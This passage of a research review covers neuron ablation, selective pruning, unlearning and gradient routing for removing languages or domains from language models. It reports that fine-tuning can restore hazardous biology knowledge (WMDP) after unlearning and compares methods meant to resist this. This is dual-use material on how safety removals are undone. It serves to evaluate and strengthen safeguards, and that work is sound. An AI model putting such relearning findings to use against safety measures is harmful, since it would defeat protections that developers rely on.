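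The results at the 0.5% cut-off may also overstate how task-specific the neurons are. Onami and colleagues tried three cut-offs and chose 0.5% because the neurons looked most task-specific there. At 1%, performance on all tasks dropped to nearly zero. The result would be stronger if it also held at 0.5% on tasks that weren't used to choose the cut-off.

The legal tests provide weak evidence of neurons for law in general. In the three models with the most specific neurons, ablating the set for one legal test tended to lower scores on the other two, even though the three tests cover different legal systems and languages. But in several models the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense. The tests for those subjects are multiple-choice too, so some of the legal neurons may be for answering exam questions rather than for law.

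In *MMNeuron* (2024), Huo and colleagues looked for domain-specific neurons in models that process both images and text. Onami and colleagues cite it among earlier neuron studies and note that these studies often lack controlled comparisons with other domains.

### Language, logic, physics and social reasoning

Han and colleagues defined their four domains by the networks that support them in the human brain. Their "formal reasoning" domain combines nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven code and algorithm tasks, so the study doesn't separate code from mathematics. The other three domains have eight or nine tasks each. In a physical task, the model might have to judge whether an object floats or sinks, and in a social task, how someone feels after winning a competition.

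The average accuracy drops, in percentage points, differ greatly between the domains:

| Domain whose neurons were overridden | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The language neurons are by far the most selective. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

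In Qwen2.5-32B, they repeated the experiment with between 0.05% and 5% of neurons:

| Neurons overridden per task | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The difference between domains is significant at every cut-off, but the ratio falls as the list gets longer, as it does for language neurons. Ablating a set large enough to lower the target domain's accuracy by 43 points also lowers accuracy in the other domains by nearly 17 points.

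#### What the replacement adds

Han and colleagues took their replacement values from a similar problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. This removes the evidence for the right answer and also adds evidence for a wrong one. It does much more damage than zero or mean ablation, as their results for Qwen2.5-32B show:

| Domain | Value from another problem | Mean | Zero |
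|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The table gives the drop on other tasks in the same domain. With all three replacements, this drop is larger than the drop in other domains, so the claim that the neurons are domain-specific holds. But most of the damage in the main experiment comes from misleading the model, and much less comes from losing the neurons' information.

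#### Reasoning or wording

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Neurons that respond to that template would look like neurons for physical reasoning.

Han and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first applied the method to GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that could do the language tasks but failed the rest. The neurons for its language tasks were separate from the others, but those for the three kinds of reasoning showed little separation from each other, so the prompts alone don't produce the pattern.

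The researchers also used a model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. Grouping the tasks by these vectors recovered the four domains much less accurately than grouping them by shared neurons (0.39 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After controlling for prompt similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, but this effect was much smaller when similarity was measured with sentence vectors than with simpler measures of wording. Similar prompts therefore probably explain part of the overlap.

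Neither check deals with the form of the answer. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their effect at the last token before the answer, and many arithmetic and code tasks end in a number. Neurons that help the model write numbers could therefore be important for both without being involved in reasoning. This can't explain all of the overlap, because some code tasks have words as answers and half of the main arithmetic tasks spell the numbers out. A further test could ask whether a sum is odd or even rather than for the sum itself, which would keep the arithmetic but change the form of the answer. If ablating the same neurons still damaged performance, they would be more likely to be arithmetic neurons.

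## Removing a language or domain permanently

When Tang and colleagues set language neurons to zero while the model ran, they suppressed a language without removing it. The weights stayed the same, so anyone who runs the model without the intervention gets the language back. Removing a language permanently means changing the weights so that the model can no longer use it, even without the intervention.

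You can easily make zero ablation permanent by setting the neuron's output weights to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream on any input. The edited model gets the same test scores as the ablated one, but you can't tell from those scores whether the ability will return. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) defines robust unlearning as training a model that lacks the internal mechanisms for a task, rather than one that merely performs badly at it.

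A claim of removal needs three kinds of evidence:

- The ability is gone in every format. The top neurons for a subject depend partly on the question format, as Zhou and colleagues found, so pruning for one format may spare the other.
- Other abilities survive.
- Modest retraining doesn't bring the ability back. Any model can learn with enough data, so the fair comparison is with a model that never saw the unwanted text. Relearning should take about as long in both.

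Removing a subject in every format includes removing it in every language. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can be much weaker across more distant languages and different scripts. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script and found that facts unlearned in one language could still be retrieved in many of the others. Most of the worst cases were languages with little training text, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently difficult.

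### Selective pruning step by step

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed the ability to predict program code from models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method needs only a sample of the unwanted text and a sample of the text to keep:

1. Run both samples through the model, about 100,000 next-token predictions, and record each feed-forward neuron's average absolute activation on each.
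2. Divide the average on the unwanted text by the average on the text to keep.
3. Take the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios and set their input weights, biases and output weights to zero.
4. Recalculate the ratios in the pruned model and repeat.

In symbols, with $I_j(D)$ for neuron $j$'s average absolute activation on dataset $D$ and a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero, the score is

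$$\mathrm{Score}_j = \frac{I_j(D_{\text{unwanted}})}{I_j(D_{\text{keep}}) + \epsilon}.$$

A neuron that averages 0.60 on code and 0.10 on other text scores about 6, while one that averages 0.90 on both scores about 1, so the method does not remove the second neuron until late. Like LAPE, the score does not account for the output weights, and a nearly inactive neuron can get a high ratio.

The researchers recalculated the neuron ranking as they pruned because other neurons may take over from the pruned ones, but recalculating helped only slightly. When they ranked the neurons just once, code performance sometimes improved again as they pruned more.

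They ran 50 steps, enough to prune every feed-forward neuron, and measured the damage along the way. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, pruning that lowered next-token accuracy on code by 35% lowered it by 5% on general text, and an 80% drop on code came with a 20% drop on general text. By the time perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on general text had doubled. This means loss rose by 4.2 on code and 0.7 on general text, a selectivity ratio of 6. The pruning is clearly selective, but a model whose perplexity on general text has doubled is much worse overall.

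Pochinkov and Schoots could also do the reverse, removing a model's ability on general text while keeping its ability on code. However, average absolute activation was no longer the best score for choosing which feed-forward neurons to prune, and some ways of pruning attention did worse than random pruning. Even random pruning produced a gap between the two kinds of text, and its size depended on which kind they were trying to keep, so some of the apparent selectivity comes from performance on one kind of text being easier to damage. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, which is what you would expect if programming languages share neurons.

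The models also differed in how much the type of neuron pruned mattered. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy drops on code and general text was 59.6 points when they pruned feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the two figures were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. The OPT developers used dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, and the Pythia developers didn't. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, but the models differ in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

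A high ratio doesn't guarantee that a neuron is safe to remove. In LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers pruned 0.5% of feed-forward and 0.5% of attention neurons to reduce toxic comments. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in English, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After they pruned the same amount again, the score fell to zero and perplexity exceeded 100,000. They think the second round removed a few critical feed-forward neurons, which would be consistent with the shared core that other ablation studies have found.

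Pochinkov and Schoots didn't test retraining because of its cost. They also left open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code.

*Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) has the opposite goal of keeping one language while making the model smaller. Pruning 25% of Llama3-8B's neurons to keep German lowered its score on the question-answering test XQuAD from 52.9 to 48.3 and its general score from 64.1 to 54.7. These scores don't measure how much of the other languages remains, so we can't conclude from them that pruning to keep German removes French.

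### How quickly abilities return

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) retrained their models after pruning them. They trained DistilBERT, a small encoder, to label names in text, then pruned the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The F1 score for labelling names fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it had risen to 0.915.

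The model had originally learned the task in three passes, so relearning it took almost as much training, which makes the recovery less striking. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more harm than pruning the place-name neurons. The experiment still shows that a model can rebuild an ability in its remaining neurons. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had previously responded to similar words.

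Most of the newer evidence comes from unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge. The usual test is WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing earns 25%. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood fine-tuning. Nearly all of the biology score came back after 200 training steps with eight examples each. *BLADE* (2026) introduces another unlearning method, which also becomes less effective when the model trains on the forgotten material again.

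Recovery after training on the forgotten material could simply be new learning. Two experiments rule this out for much of the effect:

- *Erase or Hide?* (2025) unlearned a set of facts in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until its accuracy on them was 0%. Fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of the facts then brought back much of the rest, which the new training data didn't contain.
- Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, fine-tuned unlearned models on ordinary instructions after taking out the life-science examples. In Intern-S2, a mixture-of-experts model, the biology score rose from 37.4% to 82.0%, close to the original 83.4%.

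*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that harmless data can bring forgotten content back, and attributes this to syntax. These results show why a low score right after an edit is weak evidence of removal, although they concern facts rather than languages, and most unlearning methods don't delete neurons.

### Where the ability survives

If an ability returns after researchers delete whole neurons, redundancy is the most likely explanation. The gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activity, and the gradient for its input weights is proportional to its output weights. If both sets of weights are zero, both gradients are zero too, so ordinary training can't revive the neuron and the ability has to return through other neurons. If only one set is zero, the same neuron can learn again.

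Zhang and colleagues zeroed LLaMA-2's shared core and then retrained the model. It needed about a hundred times as much Chinese text to recover its Chinese when they held the core's weights at zero as when they let them change. But keeping the zeros fixed offers little protection once the model is public, because anyone retraining it can let those weights change or add new neurons.

Part of a removed language or domain can also survive in components it shares with others. If the model's knowledge of Chinese grammar sits partly in neurons that Japanese or English also needs, selective pruning will spare those neurons, and retraining can use them to recover Chinese.

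The ability may also remain intact while the output is suppressed. *Erase or Hide?* finds that unlearning works more by strengthening influences against the answer than by weakening those that support it. Retraining then only has to undo the suppression. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mainly changes the directions along which the model's internal states vary most, and that retraining easily reverses these changes. Its method targets directions along which they vary less, where changes are harder to reverse.

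### Losing Chinese output but not Chinese

A model that can no longer write Chinese may still understand a Chinese question and answer it in English, so blocking a language's output is easy to mistake for removing the language. For example, with its late French experts switched off, Qwen3-30B-A3B still solved problems written in French but stopped answering in French.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports similar behaviour for individual neurons. Switching off 1,000 neurons that help move the model's internal states towards the output language left some answers coherent but in another language, typically a related or neighbouring one, such as Chinese for a Japanese question. Switching off 1,000 neurons on the input side instead made Llama 3 8B produce gibberish.

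Varying the language of the question and the answer separately would tell these losses apart:

| What the model has lost | Chinese question, Chinese answer | Chinese question, English answer | English question, Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Chinese | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Understanding Chinese | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

English questions with English answers serve as the control. A Chinese multiple-choice exam is also useful because the model has to write very little. Researchers should then briefly retrain the model on Chinese text about a few topics. If its Chinese recovers on other topics too, most of the ability was still there.

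*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* varies the two languages in this way and finds large differences in access, but it removes facts rather than a language. Nobody appears to have run the full set of tests, including retraining, on a model with a language permanently pruned.

### From the base model to the chat model

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, so a list of neurons is more useful if it still works afterwards. The full results of Le and Li's test, which applied CRANE's neurons from LLaMA-2-7B to the chat version, give a mixed answer. These are the drops in exam accuracy, in percentage points:

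| Neurons zeroed | English: base | English: chat | Chinese: base | Chinese: chat | Vietnamese: base | Vietnamese: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Chinese | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | 10.6 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 12.0 |

In the chat model, the Vietnamese neurons keep most of their effect on Vietnamese, but the Chinese neurons, which were already weak, have almost no effect on Chinese. Zeroing the English neurons lowers the English score only slightly more than zeroing the Vietnamese neurons does, and it harms Vietnamese more than twice as much as English. It also harms written answers more in Vietnamese than in English, with losses of 3.8 and 2.0 points on a ten-point scale.

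In the chat model, removing any of the three sets damages Vietnamese the most, so Vietnamese may simply be easier to damage in that model. Le and Li report no random control for the chat model, which would have helped to check this. Still, removing the Vietnamese set lowers the Vietnamese score by far more than removing either of the other two.

Zhou and colleagues offer some reason to expect neuron lists to carry over. In the mixture-of-experts models they followed through training, neuron importance rankings at neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.997 to 0.998 after pretraining, compared with 0.842 to 0.939 during pretraining.

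Neither result shows that removal would survive chat training, because Le and Li zeroed the neurons after that training. To test this, they would have had to prune the base model, train it for chat, and then check whether it regained its ability in Vietnamese.

### Confining an ability during training

To prune an ability, a developer has to find it after training has spread it through the model. Cloud and colleagues think this may be why pruned models relearn so quickly. They propose gradient routing, which lets selected text update only parts of the network chosen in advance, so that the developer can delete those parts after training.

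In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. Unlabelled text updated the whole model, while text labelled as Spanish updated only the reserved parts and the word embeddings. For text labelled as English, they set the reserved parts to zero, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.

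After the reserved parts were deleted, the model was nearly as bad at Spanish as one trained without any Spanish. The method also worked when some labels were missing. With 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the model kept only as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. Unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the reserved parts anyway, because the model was already using them for Spanish.

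Shilov and colleagues tested relearning only for biology, in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model took 350 training steps to relearn biology, the same as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. A model that had gone through conventional unlearning took 50. Their method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. The Spanish result is the closest so far to a clean removal of a language, but it comes from a tiny model and simple stories. The main measure was how well the model predicted Spanish text, which doesn't separate understanding Spanish from writing it.

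*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several domains and larger models. The researchers gave an 800-million-parameter model a small removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had about the same effect as training a model without that domain's text, and the ability was about as hard to restore with a small amount of fine-tuning as it was to add to a model trained that way. The effect of removal matched that of training without the text in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

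These methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead start with a finished mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, they add copies of the eight experts whose use rises most from general text to dangerous text. They train the model so that, among the experts, dangerous text updates only the copies, and then they delete the copies. A light round of conventional unlearning follows. These are biology scores on WMDP for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

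| Version | Before ordinary fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| Best conventional unlearning | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Added experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Added experts present during fine-tuning, then deleted | 32.4 | 42.8 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise that the score rises to only 42.8%, but this result depends on keeping the added experts during fine-tuning so that they absorb whatever the model relearns. The public model doesn't include those experts, so the relevant score after someone downloads and fine-tunes it is 63.0%. That is better than conventional unlearning, but fine-tuning still restores about 60% of the removed score.

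Choosing between these approaches may be easier for languages than for dangerous knowledge. Software can identify a text's language accurately and with little compute, so a developer who never wants the model to know Chinese can leave most Chinese text out of the training data. Confinement is more useful for a developer who wants versions with and without Chinese from one training run. Pruning takes the least compute if the model already exists, but the evidence that it removes a language permanently is the weakest.
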